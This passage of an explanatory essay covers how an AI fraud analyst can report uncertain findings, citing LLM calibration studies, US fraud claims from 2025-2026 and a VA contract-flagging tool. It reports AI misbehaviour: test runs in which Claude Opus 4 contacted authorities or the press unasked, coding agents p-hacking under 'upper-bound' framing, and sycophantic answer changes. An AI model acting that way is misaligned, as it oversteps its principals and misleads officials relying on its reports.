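The second experiment also halved and doubled the width of the range, which made little difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers apparently noticed the range but paid little attention to its width. This matters for fraud estimates because they are often much less precise than unemployment figures. If the top of a range is more than twice the bottom, the analyst should explain what that means for the decision. The experiments measured trust and perceived uncertainty, so they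 do not show whether officials make better decisions when they see a range.

Counts are easier to reason with than percentages. In 1998, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors to work out the chance that a patient had a disease. The doctors were right 10% of the time when given percentages and 46% of the time when given *natural frequencies*, such as "10 of every 1,000 women have the disease, and 8 of those 10 test positive". A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a smaller improvement, from about 4% to 24%. Since most people still got the answer wrong with counts, an analyst should do the calculation for its readers and report the result as a number of accounts.

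AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study in which access to AI advice reduced "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. The advice was presumably often wrong. An official who would have left a difficult file open might close it because the AI analyst's report seems to settle the matter.

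### How well calibrated are language models?

A model is well *calibrated* if about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence prove true. The best language models are fairly well calibrated on short questions, but most of the evidence shows that they are overconfident on longer and harder tasks, which are more like fraud analysis.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed among four options and honestly reported 25% confidence would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored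 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest. The score also rewards knowing the answers, so it is not a pure measure of calibration.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven older models and found that they averaged 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. They tended to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. In one of the hardest tasks, predicting a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but their real chance of being right was 9.6%. Judging from a few records whether a stranger lied on a form is hard in a similar way, because the records often don't contain the answer.

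Models also tend to be too optimistic about finished work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had AI agents judge whether software repairs by the same model had worked. On 100 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its repairs an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% when the real rate was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when it was 27%. Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable. When all three predicted the results in advance, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

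One cause may be that models favor their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models on identical answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. The effect may be much smaller in newer models, though the evidence for this comes from a test of leniency toward misconduct, not confidence in an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model graded bad behavior only 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude was responsible.

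An agency that wants a model to rate a flag should therefore use a separate session and not reveal that the same model raised the flag. This would remove one source of bias, but the model could still make the same mistake in both sessions.

### What happens when a model looks for wrongdoing?

*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov et al., 2026) tested LLMs on a task close to fraud review. A backtest shows how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices, and a careless or dishonest analyst can make the strategy look better by letting it use information from the future. The researchers wrote 48 flawed backtests and a nearly identical sound version of each.

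When simply asked to audit the code, DeepSeek V4 Flash correctly identified 35 of the 48 flawed backtests but also flagged 45 of the 48 sound ones. Giving it a list of possible flaws reduced the false flags to 10. When it was also told that sound backtests were common, it made no false flags and still caught every flawed one. GPT-4o mini still flagged 38 of the 48 sound backtests after the same warning.

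Even in audits where the models stated confidence above 85%, they flagged 35% of the sound backtests, so high confidence didn't make a flag safe to act on.

Even with no false flags in 48 sound cases, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 7.4%. In a program where 1% of claimants commit fraud, only about 12% of the flags from a system with that rate would be correct, even if it caught every fraudster.

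DeepSeek's false flags also varied with its assigned role, from none as an "auditor" to six as a "risk manager". Kaddour and colleagues found that telling a model to look for bugs made its estimates less overconfident. The two results are compatible because both instructions made the model more likely to find fault. A fraud analyst that reviews its own flags should look for faults in the accusation by trying to show that the claimant is innocent.

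### Why is a random check better than stated confidence?

Training can make a model's confidence a better indicator of whether it has succeeded. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small model on the recorded outcomes of tasks in text-based environments and a simulated shop. After training, the model gave a successful attempt higher confidence than a failed one between 68% and 85% of the time, up from about 50%.

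But the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar cases. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked how often they were right. In other fields, it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer, so a model that made the same mistake every time would stay confident. A new benefit rule or a new kind of fraud could lead an AI analyst to repeat a mistake with the same confidence.

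Good average calibration can also hide a group for which the confidence is badly wrong. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a model whose calibration error on Portuguese requests averaged 4.5 percentage points but was 31 points on those about dates and times. The danger is greatest where a detector is worst at separating fraud from honest cases. In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026), a detector's calibration error was 18 to 37 points in settings where it separated them poorly, compared with at most 9 points where it separated them best.

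A random check of the agency's own flags avoids much of this uncertainty. It measures the current system on the current program and exposes the model's consistent mistakes. An outsider can repeat the check, but nobody can verify a 94% confidence by reading the file. The agency can also calculate the result separately for each group if it has enough cases from each. HMRC's travel check would have looked very different with a separate result for Northern Ireland.

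The check is reliable only if the cases are labeled correctly. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), correcting wrongly graded answers raised the measured accuracy of two models by three and four percentage points, which made their confidence look better justified. Investigators therefore need to decide what counts as fraud before they open the files.

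Stated confidence can still help the agency decide which files to review first if investigators confirm more fraud among the high-confidence flags. Sometimes it is useless even for this. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a model, run on users' own devices, whose stated confidence was about 99% whether it was right or wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a rent-assistance program has 100,000 claimants. An AI analyst flags 2,000 of them because each shares a bank account with another claimant. The agency picks 100 of the 2,000 at random for investigators to examine. The investigators confirm fraud in 30 cases, clear 55 and can't resolve the other 15.

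Between 30% (if all 15 unresolved claimants are innocent) and 45% (if all 15 are guilty) of the sample is fraudulent, assuming the investigators were right about the other 85 accounts.

The sample may also contain more or less fraud than the full 2,000 by chance. A Wilson interval, a standard way to allow for this, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found in the sample, n is the sample size of 100, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the agency repeated the check many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share.

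| If the 15 unresolved claimants are | Share of sample | 95% interval | Fraudulent accounts among the 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All innocent | 30% | 22% to 40% | 440 to 790 |
| All guilty | 45% | 36% to 55% | 710 to 1,100 |

The analyst doesn't know which row is closer to the truth, so it should report the full range of 22% to 55%, or roughly 440 to 1,100 accounts. No single term on ODNI's scale fits, because the range covers most of "unlikely" and all of "roughly even chance".

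Ignoring the unresolved cases would give 30 out of 85, or 35%. That would be reasonable only if the unresolved claimants were like the resolved ones. At HMRC they differed, since most of the cases that took longest to close proved ineligible. In this program the bias could go the other way, for example if the claimants who didn't reply were mostly ill or had moved.

Resolving the 15 unresolved cases would narrow the range more than checking a much larger sample. With all 100 cases resolved, the range would be at most about 19 percentage points wide, compared with 33 now. If the agency instead checked 400 accounts and again left 15% unresolved, the range would still be about 24 points wide.

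The agency could also have a second AI model label all 2,000 flags. Suppose it labels 880 of them (44%) as fraud. On the 85 accounts that investigators resolved, it recognized 24 of the 30 frauds and cleared 44 of the 55 innocent claimants, so it was right 80% of the time in each group. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that corrects for such mistakes:

true share = (share labeled fraud + share of innocent cases cleared − 1) ÷ (share of frauds recognized + share of innocent cases cleared − 1)

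The result is (0.44 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 40%, or about 800 accounts. If the model had cleared 40 innocent claimants instead of 44, the estimate would fall to about 630. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such corrections are unstable when the checked sample is small, and that the tests it proposes can miss differences between the checked cases and the rest. The second model's labels are therefore a poor reason to narrow the reported range.

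None of this measures how much fraud the system missed, because nobody checked the 98,000 unflagged accounts. Even if investigators checked 300 of them at random and found no fraud, as many as 1.3% of all unflagged accounts, or about 1,240, could still be fraudulent. That is more than the highest estimate of the number of fraudulent accounts among those flagged.

### A bad summary and a good one

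A manager in a hurry might receive this:

> Our AI system has identified 2,000 fraudulent accounts with 94% confidence. This fraud costs taxpayers $12 million a year. We recommend suspending payments to these accounts immediately.

The first sentence describes flagged accounts as fraudulent, although investigators cleared more than half of the accounts they checked. The 94% is the model's own confidence, and the random check contradicts it. The $12 million is the total the program pays to the 2,000 accounts, an average of $6,000 each, and includes payments to honest claimants. If fraudulent accounts receive the same average, the fraud costs between $2.6 million and $6.6 million. Suspending all the payments would cut off between 900 and 1,560 innocent claimants.

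A better summary takes longer to read:

> We flagged 2,000 of the program's 100,000 accounts because each shares a bank account with another claimant. We estimate that between 440 and 1,100 of the 2,000 are fraudulent. Investigators examined 100 randomly chosen flagged accounts. In 30 cases, documents showed that the claimant had knowingly given false information, though no court has ruled on these cases. Investigators cleared 55 claimants, most of whom shared an account with a relative or had a charity manage their money. The other 15 have not replied, and we do not treat silence as evidence of fraud. We compared all 2,000 accounts with household records, but we do not have a list of charities that manage claimants' money, which could clear many of the remaining accounts. We did not check unflagged accounts, so we cannot estimate total fraud in the program. These results justify reviewing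 all 2,000 files and asking claimants who controls the bank account, but not suspending payments because of the flag alone. We will revise the estimate when investigators close the 15 open cases.

A manager who reads only the first paragraph still sees the range. Readers can judge the evidence from the sample's size, how the agency chose it and the number of open cases, although the summary gives no confidence level.

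### Reporting on a single account

An official deciding about one claimant needs to know how often the flags are right and what other evidence there is about that claimant. Suppose 24 of the 30 confirmed frauds and 11 of the 55 cleared accounts also shared a phone number with another claimant. A shared number is four times as common among the frauds (80%) as among the cleared accounts (20%). Of the 35 resolved accounts with a shared number, 24 (69%) were fraudulent.

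With only 35 accounts, the 95% interval runs from 52% to 81%, before allowing for the unresolved cases. The analyst should also test the phone number on a new sample. If the analyst searched dozens of details to find one that separated the frauds from the honest accounts, the pattern may be a coincidence. For now, it can report that the shared number strengthens the suspicion and that an investigator should ask about it.

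### What every report should contain

A report on one account or on thousands should include:

- What the analyst observed. It should name the records, their dates and the rule that produced the flag, and keep them apart from its interpretation. "Two claimants use the same bank account" is an observation, while "two claimants are working together" is an inference.
- The innocent explanations it tested. It should state what evidence it used to test each one, and list those it could not test for lack of data.
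- The precision of the flags and how the agency measured it. This includes the size of the sample, whether the agency chose it at random, what investigators counted as fraud and the range that allows for chance. If nobody has checked any flags, the report should state that the precision is unknown.
- The unresolved cases. The analyst should give their number, explain why they are still open and calculate the result with all of them counted as innocent and then as guilty.
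- What would change the conclusion. For an account flagged over a shared bank account, a letter from a charity that manages the claimant's money might clear her, while proof that someone else controls the account without her knowledge would make her a possible victim.
- Which responses the evidence can and cannot support. A flag may justify a review or a phone call but not a suspension, a debt notice or a public accusation. The analyst should identify the missing evidence that a harsher response would require, and leave the agency to decide how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

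## What should an AI analyst do when its findings will be used politically?

An AI analyst should apply the same standard of evidence no matter who benefits from its findings. It should also write those findings so that the main limitation is still clear when an official quotes only one number. In the United States in 2025 and 2026, officials repeatedly based claims about fraud on incomplete records, flags and contract values, sometimes leaving out qualifications their own agencies had already published.

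### How missing death dates became payments to the dead

In February 2025, Elon Musk was running a government cost-cutting team called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). That month he posted a chart that grouped the people in the records of Social Security, the main US public pension program, by age. The chart listed more than 20.7 million people aged 100 or older. PolitiFact reported that a Trump fan page on Facebook soon claimed Musk had found "millions over the age of 140" receiving benefits.

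The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) had explained these records two years earlier. It counted about 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier whose main Social Security record had no date of death, though only about 86,000 people that old were living in the country. The auditors thought most of the others had died decades ago, before the agency received death reports electronically.

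Fortune (2025) gave another explanation, that old software turns a missing birth date into an age of more than 150. That may account for some of the most extreme ages, but many of the records belonged to real people. One belonged to a man who was born in 1895 and died in 1956. The agency paid his widow until 1973 and knew when he had died, but nobody had copied his date of death into his main record.

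About 44,000 of the 18.9 million people, or 0.2%, were receiving payments. A missing date of death did not make those payments fraudulent, because a living 102-year-old correctly has none. There were about 86,000 living centenarians, so most or all of the 44,000 could have been entitled to their money.

On February 18, 2025, President Trump said that "millions and millions" of people over 100 might be receiving Social Security benefits. About 89,000 recipients were aged 99 or older, according to *Trump, Musk Exaggerate Scale of Improper Social Security Payments to the Dead*. The next day Lee Dudek, the acting head of the Social Security Administration, explained that people without a recorded death were not necessarily being paid. The agency had also been automatically stopping payments to anyone older than 115 since 2015 (Fortune, 2025).

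Two weeks later, Trump read the numbers to Congress, including 3.5 million people aged 140 to 149, and added that "money is being paid to many of them". In the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025), published the next day, Dudek thanked him for highlighting the inconsistencies. The correction was half a sentence saying that these people "may not be receiving benefits", although the agency knew that almost none of them were.

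The missing death dates also mattered for other reasons. Other agencies use Social Security's list of deaths to stop payments, and that list left out more than one in ten of the dead. Between 2016 and 2020, employers and workers reported $8.5 billion of earnings under 139,211 numbers that belonged to people aged 100 or older. One number appeared on 405 wage reports. Some people were presumably using dead people's numbers to work, which is a different problem from collecting their pensions.

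### Two probable frauds in 110,000 telephone claims

In March 2025, DOGE engineer Aram Moghaddassi told Fox News that 40% of calls to Social Security to change bank details came from fraudsters. The agency had actually found that 40% of its direct deposit fraud involved a phone call, according to Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025).

Suppose the agency gets a million such calls and suffers 1,000 frauds, 400 of them by phone. Phone calls then account for 40% of the frauds, but only 0.04% of the calls are fraudulent. Musk and Vice President JD Vance both repeated the mistaken claim that 40% of calls were fraudulent.

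That month the agency announced that people could no longer claim benefits by phone. It backed down within weeks and in April began checking phone claims for fraud instead. It expected to flag about 70,000 of 4.5 million claims a year, or 1.6%, according to The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025).

An internal document from May showed that the Social Security Administration's phone fraud check had found two claims with a high probability of fraud among more than 110,000. It had flagged fewer than 1% of the claims. If it flagged 1,000 claims, 0.2% of the flags led to a probable fraud. To run the check, the agency held retirement and survivors' claims for three days, including unflagged ones, and retirement claims took 25% longer to process. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reported that the agency then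 dropped the hold.

Dudek, by then an adviser at the agency, replied that it had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days. His figure covered all transactions involving direct deposit, online and by phone, while the two probable frauds came only from new phone claims. Both figures could be correct, so critics of the check would be wrong to cite the two cases as proof that nobody steals benefits by changing bank details over the phone. The check may also have deterred some fraudsters, which the count doesn't measure.

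Fortune (2025) quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as suggesting that the agency could test for fraud by stopping payments and listening for complaints, because "whoever screams is the one stealing". In Britain's child benefit check, however, parents who had moved abroad were less likely to answer than those who were still entitled to the money. An honest person who needs the payment for rent has a strong reason to complain, while a thief may keep quiet to avoid attention.

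### How suspicion becomes a total

An agency that adds up everything it paid to the parties it flagged, and calls the sum suspected fraud, assumes that every flag is right and that every dollar paid to a dishonest party was stolen. A better estimate is:

fraud = payments to flagged parties × share paid to dishonest parties × share of those payments obtained by fraud

Suppose an agency flags companies that received $1 billion. If 30% of the money went to dishonest companies, and 40% of what they billed was false, the fraud comes to $120 million, so a headline figure of $1 billion would be more than eight times the actual amount.

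The Task Force to Eliminate Fraud, which Vance chairs, produced a total of this kind in April 2026. *Republicans Are Rooting Out Billions in Fraud* (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026) reports that 392 businesses had received 895 contracts, worth $6.3 billion, without anyone verifying that the businesses were real. *JD Vance's task force flags nearly $6.3B in government contracts* (Ward and Koch, 2026) reports that the government began writing to the businesses and gave them 30 days to prove that they were legitimate and had a physical address.

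At that point, officials knew that a check was missing, which is a good reason to send a letter. But the White House's *Trump Administration’s Full-Scale War on Fraud* lists the whole $6.3 billion as "suspected fraudulent government contracts". Blackburn's office went further and warned that companies failing the test would face consequences "for stealing taxpayer dollars". Some of these companies may have moved offices or delivered everything they sold.

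Other totals changed in similar ways.

| Amount | What it measured | How officials described it |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 billion | A year of Medicare payments to about 800 hospices and home health agencies | Funding the administration had "suspended" |
| $22.2 billion | Pandemic loans sent for collection because of suspected fraud or late payment | "Fraudulent" funds, apparently counted as recovered |
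| $245.7 billion | Estimated fraud identified since January 2025 | $250 billion "found" since Vance took charge |

The White House seems to have reported the previous year's payments to the hospices and home health agencies instead of the $70 million that CMS had withheld.

The Small Business Administration described a group of loans as "suspected fraudulent or delinquent". The White House's list of achievements dropped "suspected", and its later online ledger also dropped "delinquent". GovIntegrity (2026) notes in *The White House’s New Fraud Ledger Doesn’t Add Up* that these loans probably make up nearly all of the $22.6 billion the ledger lists as "enforced" for that agency. *The Fraud Ledger* (White House, 2026) defines "enforced" as money recovered, but sending a debt for collection doesn't recover it.

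GovIntegrity also could not reproduce the agency's figure of $122.9 billion in "uncovered" fraud, which is half of the ledger's total. The agency's inspector general had already estimated in 2023 that more than $200 billion in pandemic loans might have gone to fraudsters, so some or all of the $122.9 billion may be suspected fraud that had already been counted.

Vance's $250 billion is presumably the ledger's total, rounded up. He said his task force had found that amount since the president made him "the fraud czar", but the ledger starts more than a year before then. Political Wire's *White House Claim of $250 Billion in Fraud Questionable* (2026) quotes the New York Times as finding that some of the task force's figures relied on temporary pauses in funding and on cases from before Trump's second term.

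In August 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which helps run federal contracting, announced $13 billion in suspected fraud by contractors, and its head promised in the announcement to help recover "every dollar you stole". According to MeriTalk, the agency didn't name the contractors, give the number of cases or explain how it calculated the total. Washington Technology's *GSA claims $13 billion in suspected fraud* (2026) found that the examples GSA reportedly gave Breitbart involved about $117 million in alleged fraud and $29 million in settlements, and that they predated the task force.

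The ledger credited GSA with preventing $202.2 million in fraud and recovering $29.5 million, according to Government Executive's *GSA says it’s uncovered ‘record-setting’ $13B in suspected procurement fraud* (2026). Those figures don't disprove the $13 billion in suspected fraud, because investigations can take years, but nobody outside the government can check that estimate.

Inflated totals can also make impossible promises sound reasonable. In January 2026, Trump said that stopping fraud would balance the federal budget. Even the highest estimate of annual losses, $521 billion, is less than a third of the 2025 deficit, according to PolitiFact's *Donald Trump said ending fraud could balance the federal budget*.

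### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US military. In March 2025, a DOGE software engineer named Sahil Lavingia built an AI tool to find VA contracts the department could cancel. The tool looked for work that seemed unnecessary rather than for fraud, but an AI fraud analyst could easily make the same mistakes.

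Lavingia had no experience in government or health care and finished the first version of the tool on his second day. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and he thought nobody could review 90,000 of them by hand in that time. The tool labeled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE", according to ProPublica, which obtained the code and showed it to experts.

A language model read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, and extracted details such as the price. Its output listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Those values add up to about $37 billion. The correct prices were available in a public database.

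The model then either flagged the contract or left it unflagged. Lavingia had told it not to flag contracts that directly supported patient care, but had not explained which other services a hospital needs. It flagged internet connections for VA offices. It also flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could do the work themselves, although the department had a hiring freeze.

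In one case, the model marked every field "not found" and concluded that the contract met the criteria for cancellation, citing the lack of evidence of direct clinical support. The contract paid for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model treated missing information as evidence against the contract, much as MiDAS treated unanswered questionnaires in Michigan.

Lavingia recalled that a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not "aggressive enough". ProPublica examined the instructions and found that every clarification made in response to a past error addressed the tool flagging too few contracts. A developer who corrects only missed cases will end up with more false flags, even if each correction seems sensible.

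Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never recommend simply following his code's output. He also said VA staff corrected the prices and no contract ended without human review. The department described several rounds of review by its experts. But before Lavingia arrived, employees defending a contract DOGE wanted to cancel sometimes had only a few hours to respond, and one email limited their response to 255 characters.

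ProPublica found that the VA had canceled at least two dozen of the contracts the tool flagged, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. That doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations. ProPublica also reported that the VA acknowledged canceling nearly 600 contracts, while Democrats on a Senate committee counted 655 and found errors in the department's lists.

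### Do language models give officials the answer they want?

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models, all now old, by asking them questions about mathematics and medicine and then challenging their answers. In about 15% of cases, the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

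Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on work closer to government analysis in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* They gave two coding agents data from published political science studies that had found little or no effect, and pressed them for a striking result. Both agents usually refused to distort the analysis. But when the researchers asked for an upper-bound estimate and described this as a responsible way to report uncertainty, the agents tried many versions of the analysis and picked out large effects.

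An official could make the same request in good faith by asking for "the maximum possible exposure to fraud". The total paid to everyone flagged correctly answers that question, but it becomes misleading if the official announces it as the amount of suspected fraud. The analyst should therefore give the best estimate next to the maximum and explain the difference.

AI developers publish rules against telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the company's models not to flatter users or change the facts in an answer because of how someone phrased the question. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out even white lies. It compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people across political divides, and asks for neutral wording and balanced information on contested questions. But it also warns against false balance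 where the evidence is clear.

These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, and the experiment with upper bounds shows that a model can fail to behave that way without stating anything false. An agency can test for this by giving the model the same records with three different requests: one from an official who expects widespread fraud, one from an official who expects none, and one that states no expectation. If the estimates differ, the agency should not publish any of them until it knows why.

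### Should a model report suspected fraud to outsiders?

An AI analyst might think that officials are misusing its findings or committing fraud themselves. In tests described in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to email and instructions to act boldly. The model sometimes contacted the authorities or the press without asking. In one test, it wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration to report that a drug company planned to falsify safety data from a clinical trial.

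*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that whistleblowing varied widely between families of models. Models did it more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when they had a more complicated task or more obvious alternatives. A model's decision to report someone can therefore depend on details unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

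False positives are the main argument against letting models report suspected fraud. Suppose models review a million sets of company records, and one in 1,000 contains serious fraud. If they flag 90% of the frauds and 1% of the honest companies, they will send 900 correct reports and 9,990 false ones, so about 92% of the reports will be false. A model also often has access to only part of a file and can't easily detect a document planted to provoke a report.

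Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough and society has no system for handling such reports. Human whistleblowers make mistakes too, but a human employee usually knows the workplace, can talk to colleagues and takes personal responsibility for the accusation. Concerns raised inside an agency sometimes get nowhere, as happened when Colleen Taylor raised hers about Robodebt with her own department.

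An agency can authorize a channel in advance for its AI analyst to report concerns. For example, it could let the analyst send a concern to the inspector general, with the records attached and a note of what the analyst had not seen. An investigator would then check the evidence before anyone outside the government heard an accusation.

### What can the analyst do?

The simplest option is to report the findings with their limits and let the official decide how to use them. This respects the official's authority and gives everyone else a record to compare with the announcement. Fact-checkers could correct the Social Security claims quickly because the inspector general had published the number of people being paid. But that number was in a footnote, and the people who repeated the chart probably never saw it.

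The analyst can make the limit harder to drop by putting it in the headline number. Compare two possible first sentences about Social Security:

> The records contain 18.9 million people aged 100 or older with no date of death.

> About 44,000 people aged 100 or older with no recorded death are receiving payments, and many of them are probably alive.

Both are accurate, but only the second answers the question most readers will ask. An official can still misquote it, but would have to change the number to claim that millions of dead people are being paid. Choosing the headline also gives the analyst some influence. The 44,000 figure would be a poor headline for a report on stolen identities, so the analyst should choose the number that answers the official's question.

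A list of names needs more safeguards than a total, because an official can act on it without reading anything else. The analyst could decline to produce a list of people or companies to cut off until the agency has set up a review. Meanwhile, it could give investigators a random sample of the flagged cases to check. With the VA tool, a reviewer who had a few hours and 255 characters couldn't do much to correct a bad list. Delay could be expensive if a criminal group is emptying its accounts, so in that case the review might be one investigator making phone calls the same afternoon.

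It also helps to ask what the official plans to do, because the right check depends on the action. If he plans a press release, the analyst can draft a sentence that is safe to publish. The official may not know yet, or may not answer truthfully, so the report should still state which uses the evidence supports. His answer may affect how much checking the analyst recommends, but it must not change the estimate.

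Finally, the analyst can refuse to write an accusation. Human staff who are reluctant to accuse people, as Michigan's were before MiDAS, can protect them from false accusations. An AI system that writes any accusation on request removes that protection, and it can write thousands in a day.

Refusing to analyze fraud data would usually be a mistake, because the official could turn to a worse tool, and Lavingia needed only two days to build one. A broad refusal would also give the AI's developer a veto over the work of an elected government. The analyst should refuse only specific requests, such as to call flagged people criminals, hide a known error or pick targets by their politics. It should say openly what it is refusing and offer an accurate version, since quietly doing the job badly would deceive the official.

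In most cases, the analyst should state the limits of its findings and put the most important limit in the headline. Whenever someone wants names or a public statement, it should ask what they plan to do, and it should insist on a review before anyone loses money or is accused.

### Does caution shelter fraudsters?

A fraudster may keep getting paid while an agency checks a flag. Officials can also use uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. Social Security declined to correct its old records after estimating in 2015 that the work would cost between $5.5 million and $9.7 million and bring little benefit. That decision left a gap in the government's defenses against fraud and kept in place the records that people later misread.

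An analyst that hedged every finding would make this problem worse. If an inspector finds that a company billed for 300 patients who don't exist, the report should say so plainly. But accuracy about weak evidence also helps investigators. They could do little with a list of 18.9 million people who are nearly all dead. The 211 Social Security numbers that each appeared on at least 50 wage reports would be a much better place to start.

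### Is weighing the consequences the official's job?

Voters can remove a minister but not an AI analyst, so the minister should decide how much harm to risk. On this view, the analyst should report the probability of fraud and let the minister weigh the consequences.

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar division of labor since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a claim depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want more certainty that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject claims, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. Rudner had anticipated this reply, pointing out that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted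 the claim that the probability is correct.

Jeffrey's division is the right default for an AI analyst, because the official has the authority to decide and can be held responsible. But Rudner's point applies to the work that produces the number, since somebody has to decide when the sample is large enough and what to count as fraud. The analyst should state those choices and check more carefully when a mistake could leave a family without money.

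An official's authority to choose a policy doesn't include a right to misstate the findings. The Australian minister who defended Robodebt with figures he knew could not be right exceeded that authority. If an official asks the analyst to check a speech, the analyst should correct any false numbers.

### Is an AI that considers politics itself political?

An AI that made its findings sound weaker when it disliked the government, or stronger when it approved, would be taking sides, even if it believed it was preventing harm. Officials would then have good reason to distrust all its reports, including the accurate ones.

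An AI analyst should set its standard of evidence before it knows who benefits from the findings. It should use the same definition of fraud, the same treatment of unresolved cases and the same rule for headline numbers in every report. Extra checks should depend on the planned action, such as a suspension or a public accusation, rather than on which party plans it. An agency can test this by changing the names of the parties, states and officials in a file, leaving the evidence unchanged, and checking that the estimate and recommendation stay the same.

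An AI analyst that applies a fixed standard will sometimes embarrass the government's critics. In the Social Security case, it would reject both the claim that 40% of calls came from fraudsters and the claim that two cases in 110,000 prove the phone lines are safe. In Britain, it would reject both HMRC's early confidence that most of its suspensions were correct and the report that all 23,000 were mistakes.

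It also keeps policy disagreements separate from fraud. In Nextgov/FCW's *As Trump administration cries ‘fraud,’ experts worry it does more harm* (2026), Linda Miller, an anti-fraud expert who spent ten years at GAO, accused the Trump administration of "co-opting" the word "fraud" to justify closing programs it disliked. A new government may reasonably end spending it considers wasteful, but the test for fraud is the same whichever party approved the spending.

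The choice of targets can be unfair even when the analyst applies a fixed standard. If officials ask for an analysis only of states that their opponents govern, every finding could be accurate and the public would still get a distorted picture. The analyst should therefore report who chose the cases and what it did not examine, and offer to run the same analysis on the other states.
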